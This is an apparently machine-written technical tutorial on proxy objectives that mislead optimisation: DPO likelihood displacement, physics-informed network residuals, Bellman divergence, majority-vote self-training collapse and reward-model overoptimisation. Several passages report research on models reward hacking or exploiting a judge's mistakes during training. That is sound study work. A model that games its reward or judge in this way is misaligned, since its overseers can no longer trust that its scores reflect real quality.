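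### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. It inverts the previous section's formula for the optimum of training with a KL penalty to calculate each answer's score from the change in its probability. The score is β, the penalty's weight, times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability has changed, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant is impractical to compute because it involves a sum over all possible answers, but it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

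The loss for a pair is:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, π and π_ref give an answer's probability under the current and reference policies, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training begins at the reference policy, where both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer by 40. The difference between these changes is −10 − (−40) = 30. Multiplying by β gives 3, and the loss drops to 0.049. Yet the preferred answer has become about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely. The loss would also be 0.049 if the preferred answer had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had lost 20.

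Any change shared by the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers cancels in the loss. The loss does bound the gap between them, so a loss of 0.049 means the gap has widened by 30 nats, but it sets no lower limit on the probability of the preferred answer.

Probability that both answers lose must go to answers outside the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a reference policy that can give three answers. The two outcomes below are invented to fit that starting point:

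| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| First outcome | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Second outcome | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.300 |

A is 20 times as likely as B in both outcomes, so the DPO loss is the same. In the first outcome, the model mostly gives an answer that nobody compared with anything. To prevent this, the paper encourages the model to keep the total probability of A and B constant, which leads to the second outcome.

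*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) logged the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers while training GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, on 100 pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats even though the preferred answers became less likely. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, so the size of the drop is not typical.

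Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. They saw both kinds when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but raised the probability of variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

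The researchers then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the preference pair were refusals. Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations, refusal rates no longer fell.

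Those refusal rates come from small models from 2024, but later research found the same effect elsewhere. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained little probability under GRPO or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extended the analysis to models that use tools. According to its theorem, the effect is worse when wrong answers resemble correct ones or when the model already considers the wrong answers unlikely.

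Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, measured quality as well as probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the original model's. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three.

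Their explanation concerns the KL penalty behind DPO. If training changes an answer's probability by a factor t, the penalty for that answer is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The penalty is supposed to cover all possible answers, but Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the data leads to the same DPO loss. Under this narrower penalty, the optimum cuts each answer in the data to at most 0.37 of its former probability if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. They replaced t log t with a function that is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. The win rate then stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so the new loss prevented the decline but produced no clear improvement over the untrained model.

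A simpler repair is to add a term for the preferred answer's own probability, which the subtraction leaves unconstrained. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in the preferred answers' probability with such a term. But in experiments in *ECHO* (2026), the term did not prevent a related failure, in which training shifts the model's internal state in one common direction until the model's vocabulary collapses.

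DPO also subtracts the reference policy's preference, so the loss can be low while the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the rejected answer starts 50 nats ahead and training narrows its lead to 20. With β at 0.1, the loss is again 0.049, but the rejected answer is still e^20, or almost 500 million, times as likely as the preferred one.

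Yang and colleagues see this as a difference between DPO and ordinary training with a reward model, but ordinary training with a KL penalty can have the same result. At its optimum, the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's has risen by the difference in reward divided by β, which may be too little to overcome a large initial deficit. Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the loss so that a pair keeps a strong influence on training for longer.

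### Equation residuals

A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and outputs a physical quantity, such as temperature. Developers can train one without examples of correct solutions. They choose a set of points, use the network's output to compute both sides of a differential equation there, and minimise the square of the residual, which is the difference between the two sides. The loss also contains terms for the starting state and the boundaries.

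If the equation is linear, an error cancels whenever adding it to the solution changes both sides equally. Only the loss terms for the starting and boundary conditions can then reveal it. In *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation*, Koyamada and Ohtani (2026) give an example from steady heat flow in which a network with a near-zero residual produces a clearly wrong temperature field.

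Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, explain how a network can get away with this even when the loss includes the starting state. One of their test problems is a wave that moves at speed 50:

∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0

The wave starts as sin(x), so the solution is sin(x − 50t). A flat line at zero also satisfies the equation, because both derivatives are zero, but it contradicts the starting state. An ordinary network matches the wave at the start and then outputs zero almost everywhere else. The wave can't vanish without violating the equation somewhere, and the network violates it between the sampled points, which the loss doesn't cover.

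This is the same gap as the missing step in the Bellman example. Andersen and Matsubara showed it by computing the residual at 10,000 random points not used for training, where it stayed large while the training loss fell. The failure disappeared when they penalised steep changes in the residual around the training points, which makes it harder to satisfy the equation only at isolated points.

Fresh points do not expose every failure. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, Musah (2026) studied networks with two outputs that should be linked. In one problem, the output q should be the gradient of the output u, but the main equation contains only q. A network can therefore satisfy the main equation at every point with a q that is almost unrelated to u.

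Musah trained 64 pairs of networks. One network in each pair had the link built in, while the other was trained with only a small penalty for breaking it. In 53 pairs, choosing by the equation residual would have selected the penalised network, even though it broke the link by more than the allowed tolerance and the other network passed every check.

This is unsurprising, since loosening a constraint gives the optimiser more candidates, and adding candidates can't raise the lowest residual. Musah used a penalty weight of only 0.001, and a heavier penalty should make the reversal less common. The experiment also counted broken links rather than measuring the distance from the true solution. A particular integral must take a known value for any valid solution, and checking it takes little computation and ruled out 38 of the 64 penalised networks.

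### Error majorants

*Astral* (Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a zero residual with a large error. The equation is u″ = 0 between −1 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends, so the solution is zero. A tent of height h, u = h(1 − |x|), is made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the peak, where it is undefined. Unless a sampled point lands exactly on the peak, the residual is zero however tall the tent is. Conversely, a tiny, rapid ripple is close to the correct solution but has a very large residual.

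They propose training with an error majorant instead. This is a quantity that is never smaller than the true error and that people can compute without knowing the solution. For the slightly more general equation −u″ = f on the same interval, the network outputs a second function w alongside u. The majorant is the right-hand side of this inequality, where v is the true solution and the size ‖·‖ is the square root of the integral of the square:

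‖u′ − v′‖ ≤ ‖u′ − w‖ + (2/π)‖w′ + f‖

The first term on the right is small if w matches the slope of u, and the second is small if w satisfies the equation. If u has the wrong slope, no w can make both terms small.

To prove the result, let e = u − v, so that the squared error in the slope is the integral of (u′ − v′)e′. Adding and subtracting w splits this into the integrals of (u′ − w)e′ and (w − v′)e′. Since e is zero at both ends and v″ = −f, integration by parts turns the second into minus the integral of (w′ + f)e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each integral by the product of the sizes of its two factors. Because the interval has length 2 and e is zero at both ends, the size of e is at most 2/π times the size of e′. Dividing by ‖e′‖ gives the result.

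For the tent, f is zero and the true error in the slope is h√2. Setting w to zero gives a majorant of exactly h√2, and no other w can give less. The loss grows with the tent's height, so the optimiser has to flatten the tent to reduce it.

But the guarantee depends on accurate integrals. Suppose w follows the slope of the tent and switches from h to −h between two sampled points. Both terms are zero at every sampled point, so estimating the integrals from those points gives a false bound of zero. A majorant therefore also needs either a check on fresh, closely spaced points or a method that bounds the integrals rigorously.

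In Fanaskov and colleagues' experiments, the majorant was usually close to the true error. It overestimated the error by an average factor of 1.5 for a diffusion problem with strongly direction-dependent conductivity, and by 1.7 for a problem that combined diffusion with flow. It also led to a better map of where the error was. Over 100 random diffusion problems, the map's average correlation with the true error was 0.82, compared with 0.22 for the residual. The trained networks were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, or more accurate. The main drawback is that someone has to derive a majorant for each type of equation.

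Other researchers keep the ordinary loss and bound the error after training. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives lower and upper bounds that don't require the true solution. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) bounds the residual and the mismatch in the boundary and initial conditions, then multiplies these bounds by constants from a stability estimate, which limits how much a small violation of the equation can change the solution. The constants can be large if the equation is close to resonance or errors build up over time. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) also needs a stability assumption to turn a bound on the residual into a bound on the error.

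### Ask for the bound and look at its constant

Anyone relying on a loss of this kind should first ask its designer for an inequality of the form error in the target ≤ K × loss. The tolerable error divided by K is the level the loss has to reach. If value estimates must be accurate to within 5 on average, a discount of 0.99 makes K equal to 100, so the average Bellman error must be below 0.05. With a discount of 0.999, it must be below 0.005. If the run can't reach that level, the loss can't establish that the estimates are accurate enough, though they may still be, since a large K allows a large error but does not imply one.

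Showing that one candidate is more accurate than another requires an even bigger difference in loss, because the worst case for the lower-loss candidate must be better than the best case for the other. For Bellman errors, the ratio between the two losses must exceed (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 at a discount of 0.99. In the noise-free humanoid data, the root-mean-square Bellman errors of the two methods differed by a factor of only about 6. That was far too small to show which method was more accurate, and the one with the larger Bellman error was better.

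The inequality may contain terms besides the loss. In the two-part example of semi-convergence, the device's sensitivity of 0.1 gives an error bound of 10 × (residual + noise). The noise term remains even when the residual is zero, which is why that run could end far from the truth.

The bound's assumptions also need checking. The Bellman bound needs data on every step the policy might take. The bounds for physical equations need the residual everywhere, not only at sampled points, and they assume that the equation is right. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks on equations with wrong parameters. The losses were no higher than with the correct parameters, but the solutions were far off. A majorant would not have helped, because it would have measured the distance to the solution of the wrong equation.

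Sometimes no such inequality exists, as with DPO and the probability of the preferred answer. The quantity that cancels then needs to be plotted alongside the loss. For DPO, this is the average log-probability of the preferred answers, which the training code already computes at every step. A decline may be harmless, but it is a reason to read a sample of the model's current answers and see which answers have become more likely.

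## Check whether the system makes its own training targets

Some systems compute new training targets in every round from their own latest output. The proxy loss then measures how closely the new output agrees with the previous one. It can fall because the outputs are approaching the truth, or only because they are becoming more alike. Outside information, such as observed rewards or new human labels for refitting a reward model, can sometimes correct this feedback loop.

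### Repeated fitting of values

Fitted Q-evaluation, the more accurate method in the robot experiments above, is such a loop. It repeatedly fits its estimates to targets computed from a frozen copy of those estimates. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a classic counter-example in which such a loop fails, and *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) analyses why it fails.

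There are two states and one adjustable number, w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 gives them exactly.

Let the discount be 0.9, and let θ be the frozen value of w at the start of a round. Both states lead to the second state, whose estimated value is 2θ, so both targets are 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. The new w minimises the squared distance from these targets:

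(w − 1.8θ)² + (2w − 1.8θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 5.4θ, so w = 1.08θ. The estimate moves 8% further from the truth each round, even though each round minimises its loss exactly.

| Round | w before fitting | Both targets | Loss before fitting | Loss after fitting | w after fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.680 | 0.648 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 0.793 | 0.756 | 1.17 |
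| 3 | 1.17 | 2.10 | 0.925 | 0.882 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.717 | 2.589 | 2.16 |

The loss falls by about 5% within each round and jumps by about 22% when the new targets arrive, so anyone who looks at a single round sees only a falling loss.

Healthy runs can produce a sawtooth too. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, so its true value is 10 at the same discount. If the estimate starts at 0, the loss falls from 1 to 0 in the first round, from 0.81 to 0 in the second and from 0.66 to 0 in the third. The loss jumps sharply between rounds, but the starting loss shrinks as the estimate approaches 10. A starting loss that grows from round to round shows that the estimates are diverging. If it shrinks, they are settling, though not necessarily near the true value, because the starting loss is the squared Bellman error from the previous section.

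The estimates diverge because the values of both states depend on w. Fitting only the first state would multiply w by 1.8 in each round, and fitting only the second would multiply it by 0.9. Least squares gives the second state four times the influence, because a change in w moves its value twice as far, so each round multiplies w by the weighted average, 1.08.

By Asadi and colleagues' formula, w therefore grows only if the first state makes up more than a third of the data. An agent following the policy would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second, so data collected this way would make w shrink. w would also shrink if each visit to the second state had more than an 11% chance of ending the episode.

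A smaller step size only delays the divergence. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, shows this with the first state's transition alone. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), where α is the step size and γ the discount. If γ is above one half, this factor exceeds 1 for any positive α. According to the slides, the risk comes from combining three ingredients: parameters shared between states, targets computed from other estimates, and data that do not come from the policy being evaluated. Any two are safe without the third. Even with all three, divergence is not inevitable, and Asadi and colleagues note that it is rare in practice.

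### Rewarding the most common answer

A similar loop can train language models on problems without an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then makes solutions with that answer more likely. The proxy reward is agreement with the majority, while the true objective is correctness.

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p. With three votes and the simplest policy-gradient method, each rewarded correct answer raises the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to 1 − p. Each rewarded wrong answer lowers them in proportion to p. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that two-to-one votes cancel on average, which leaves only the unanimous ones. The average change in the log-odds is then proportional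 to:

p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. At exactly one half the average change is zero, but training amplifies any small deviation. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for GRPO with any odd number of votes from three upwards, in a simplified model without a KL penalty.

Adding votes makes the majority label less likely to be right when p, the chance that each answer is right, is below one half. If p is 40%, the majority of nine answers is right only 27% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 5% of the time.

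Real problems have many possible wrong answers, which changes the threshold. A correct answer with a 40% share usually wins if the other 60% is scattered over many wrong answers, but it tends to lose to a single wrong answer with 45%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that training converges to whichever answer was most common at the start. A round trained to its optimum would multiply that answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of a KL penalty relative to the previous round's policy. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64% after one round and 93% after three. Actual training takes smaller steps, and the argument assumes that the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability.

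He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. On three competition benchmarks, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the correct-answer run. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers also tuned four settings for five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

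The other rewards in that experiment measured the model's confidence, and some failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and tends to shrink as tokens are added. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that majority voting also has an obvious shortcut, since a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every problem. They reward solutions whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer. With this reward, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 51.8% after training on correct answers. The long runs by He and colleagues did not include this reward, so its resistance to late collapse is less certain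 than its early benefit.

### When correct answers die out

Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training of three models. Overall, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8%, while Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably, got worse at only 0.8%. The Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute such gains to greater consistency on problems the models could already solve.

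Lin and colleagues also looked for a warning that requires no labels. The flip rate is the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It is high while the votes are split among several answers and drops once they settle. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it dropped. The drop came before the visible fall in accuracy. They call the early period the extinction window, because a correct answer rarely recovered once a wrong one had become the majority.

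A falling flip rate is a signal to check the training, but the rate falls whether the votes settle on a wrong answer or the correct one, so a few labelled problems are still needed to tell which happened. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to trigger three changes: smaller rewards while the majority is unstable, a small reward for common minority answers, and fewer updates on problems where the vote was contested but has since settled. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 29.2% for the Llama model, compared with 24.1% under plain majority voting, and 59.7% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 57.6%.

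### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues found that more training data, which normally helps, made training on majority votes less stable. When they trained the same model for 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one test with 32 problems, almost every majority answer was wrong at the start. The model became consistently wrong on those problems, yet its scores on other benchmarks improved.

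Learning each problem separately cannot explain this, because the problems would not affect one another. Ding therefore models problems that share part of the network. The log-odds of problem i are uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is common to all problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. A change in v moves every problem towards the same answer, as a general bias towards one number would.

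Suppose half the problems lean towards one answer and half towards the other. Their pushes on v cancel on average, but random sampling moves v slightly to one side. While neither answer to a problem is strongly favoured, this shift strengthens the pushes in the same direction, so v moves further. With three votes, this continues until the favoured answers reach a probability of about 79%. After that, any shift in v decays.

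With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, so individual problems take longer to become decided as N grows. The shared v collects signal from all of them and grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger set therefore gives it more time to take over. Collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, F₀ is the initial value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and F* is the maximum of that expression.

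Ding simulated a case in which the initial majority was right for 80% of problems and each favoured answer had a probability of 62%. With λ at 0.1, collapse began at about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number, but above it the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. This threshold is close to He and colleagues' boundary because of the chosen λ. Varying λ from 0.035 to 0.28 moved the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60.

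Ding tested the cause more directly with a small Transformer trained to compare two sums of digits. Ding built one version so that any push common to all inputs cancelled out, and it never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias to its output. The theory predicted individual runs less well. For one network it implied essentially no initial risk, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the mechanism is a plausible but not established explanation of He and colleagues' result.

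### When wrong votes cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. A training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of problems, and they find that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. One wrong label therefore has little effect, and many do harm only if their errors point in a common direction. A hundred unrelated errors of length 1 add up to a length of about 10, compared with 100 if they are aligned.

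Random mistakes show why the error rate matters so little. If a correct reward r is 0 or 1 and flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% random flips, the expected update is 40% of its original size.

The researchers measured this with the cosine between two expected updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the correct-answer update was 1 within the margin of error. It was still 1 after 20% of the correct rewards were flipped at random. Flipping 20% by a rule based on solution length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made it slightly negative, meaning the update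 pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Majority-vote training even corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps. That is about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

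Training on correct answers still did better. The majority of 64 answers was correct on 74.7% of MATH-500 before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of majority-vote training, and 84.5% after 20 steps of training on correct answers. The errors of successive steps also tended slightly toward a common direction, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

These findings are compatible with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for short runs, and He and colleagues also saw majority votes keep pace with correct answers early on. The shared bias in Ding's model is an error that does not cancel. He and colleagues' long runs suggest that with large training sets, errors often become related over hundreds of steps, though this remains an open question.

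Taking the votes from another model is one way to keep a model from reinforcing its own errors. In *Co-RL*, two models train together, and each earns rewards for matching the other's majority answer. In the paper's theoretical analysis of questions with two possible answers, both models converge to the correct answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.9 can therefore bring one that starts at 0.2 to the correct answer. The theorem also implies that a model starting at 0.6, which would succeed alone, would converge to the wrong answer with a partner starting at 0.3.

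In the experiments, the partner usually helped. At the end of one long run, both models scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than when trained on their own votes. Across twelve runs, the gain over self-voting was larger when the two models disagreed more often, which fits the idea that a partner is useful if it makes different mistakes.

### Revising a text under a model judge

Self-revision creates a loop even without training. A model writes a draft, a judge scores it and comments on it, and the model revises the draft in response. The judge is often the same model with a different prompt, in which case it is likely to miss the faults that the writer tends to produce. Repeated revision can then remove the faults the judge detects while others remain or multiply.

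Suppose five revisions change a text's real quality by +0.5, +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 points. Each revision also adds polish that raises the judge's score by 0.3 points without improving the text for readers. The judge's score rises every time, by 1.9 points in total. Real quality peaks after the second revision, 0.7 points above the first draft, and ends 0.4 points above it. Scoring each draft several times would average out random variation in the judge's scores but would not remove the bonus for polish.

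Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that this kind of bias can be small at first and still persist. Updates from a general-purpose reward model had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with updates from correct answers. The remaining errors pointed in similar directions across problems, so a larger batch would not have cancelled them.

He et al. trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to arithmetic puzzles, and compared those verdicts with a program's exact checks. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as training began to exploit the judge's mistakes, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. One base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. These results are weak evidence that the method would work for revising prose, because checking whether an expression equals a given number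 is much easier than finding the expression, whereas judging an essay is not much easier than writing one.

For prose, human ratings have to replace the program. Before relying on a judge, a team can revise perhaps 20 texts for as many rounds as it plans to use, then have people rate the first, middle and last drafts in random order without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores rise between the middle and last drafts and the human ratings do not, the later rounds are not worth running.

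### Measure the starting point

Before a majority-vote run, the most useful measurement is the model's initial accuracy on a small labelled sample, problem by problem. The average alone can mislead. In the two-answer theory without shared parameters, these three models end up in very different places:

| Chance of a correct answer at the start | Average at the start | Average at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
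| 60% on every problem | 60% | 100% |
| 90% on half the problems, 20% on the rest | 55% | 50% |
| 45% on every problem | 45% | 0% |

The team can get a first estimate of the accuracy that training would reach from about 100 problems. For each problem, they sample as many solutions as training will use per vote and record whether the most common answer is correct. If it is correct for 70 problems, reinforcing the majority answers would bring accuracy to about 70%, give or take 9 points, so a model that already answers 68% correctly has little to gain. The result could be higher if learning carries over between problems, or lower because of a shared bias.

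The wrong majorities in the sample are worth checking for a shared cause, such as a default answer or a preference for short solutions. If many of them have the same cause, their errors are likely to add up, and it is better to fix that cause first or to take the labels from a program or a model of a different family.

A short pilot run can show how long a particular model lasts before it collapses. He et al. ran majority-vote training on seven models until the rewards agreed with the correct answers less than 1% of the time, which took 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training on correct answers. They describe this test as needing no labels, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the correct answers, so the pilot needs a labelled set too.

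A team can test repeated value fitting without labels by setting every reward to zero and starting from non-zero estimates. The true values are then all zero, so the estimates should shrink towards zero. With fixed features, as in the two-state example, rewards change the point the estimates should reach but not whether they approach it, so if the estimates grow in this test, the real run will diverge too. With a neural network, whose features change during training, the test can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

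## Set a limit on how far to optimise

A proxy that passes these checks will usually still fail with enough optimisation, so a run needs a limit. In language-model training, the limit is often a maximum KL divergence from the reference policy. It can also be a maximum n in best-of-n sampling, where an unchanged model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. In both cases, a small pilot can estimate where the true objective will peak, because the measured curves have a regular shape.

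### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring a whole curve with human ratings would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

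The gold reward first rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted its average gain R over the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, log is the natural logarithm, and R is in standard deviations of the gold reward. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes R peak at a larger d and a higher value.

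For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of maximum scores gives a/(2b), which is the peak's position, not its height.) With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b − b log d. It is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which corresponds to d² = 7.39 nats.

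| Distance d | KL (nats) | Samples n | Best-of-n gain | Reinforcement-learning gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 12 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 3.75 | 14.06 | 3.5 million | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 0.98 |

Both curves are flat near the top, so stopping well short of the peak gives up little of the gain. In this example, best-of-12 gains three quarters as much as best-of-1,400.

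The third column comes from a standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

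The derivation assumes that the samples almost never include the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives only two answers, with equal probability, choosing the better one can at most double its probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. For n = 1,400, every answer must be much rarer than one in two million, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of multiple-choice answers.

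### Estimate the peak from a pilot

Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives R/d = a − b d. A team can measure the true gain R at a few small values of n, plot R/d against the distance d, and fit a straight line with intercept a and slope −b. For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is log d instead.

Suppose the best-of-n curve in the table is the true one, and the team measures it at n = 4 and n = 64. The distances are 0.80 and 1.78, and the gains are 0.67 and 1.15. The line through the two points gives a = 1 and b = 0.2, so the peak is at 1,400 samples. But if the team overestimates the second gain by 0.05, the estimated peak moves to about 9,000 samples. An average of 400 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.05.

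Sampling 9,000 answers instead of 1,400 because of this mistake would lower the true gain by only 2%, although it would waste a lot of computation. The predicted gain at the peak is also more reliable than the peak's predicted position, since the same error raises the predicted gain only from 1.25 to 1.39.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and found in one test that it extrapolated well to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Using the reinforcement-learning formula requires more care. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so measurements from the very start of training can mislead. The position of its peak also depends exponentially on a/b. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20.

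The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55. A pilot on a handful of prompts could therefore easily misjudge where gold reward peaks.

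*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a family of selection methods whose strength depends on one parameter, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded and that some regularity conditions hold. Under these assumptions, if the expected true reward has risen and then fallen, stronger selection will not raise it again.

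A pilot's estimate applies only to the training setup that produced it. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier runs in the same environment to predict when reward hacking will begin in a new run. The model's rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking began. Changing the learning rate, the number of sampled answers or the order of the tasks could greatly change how hacking developed, even with the same starting model. A team that changes any of these should repeat the pilot.

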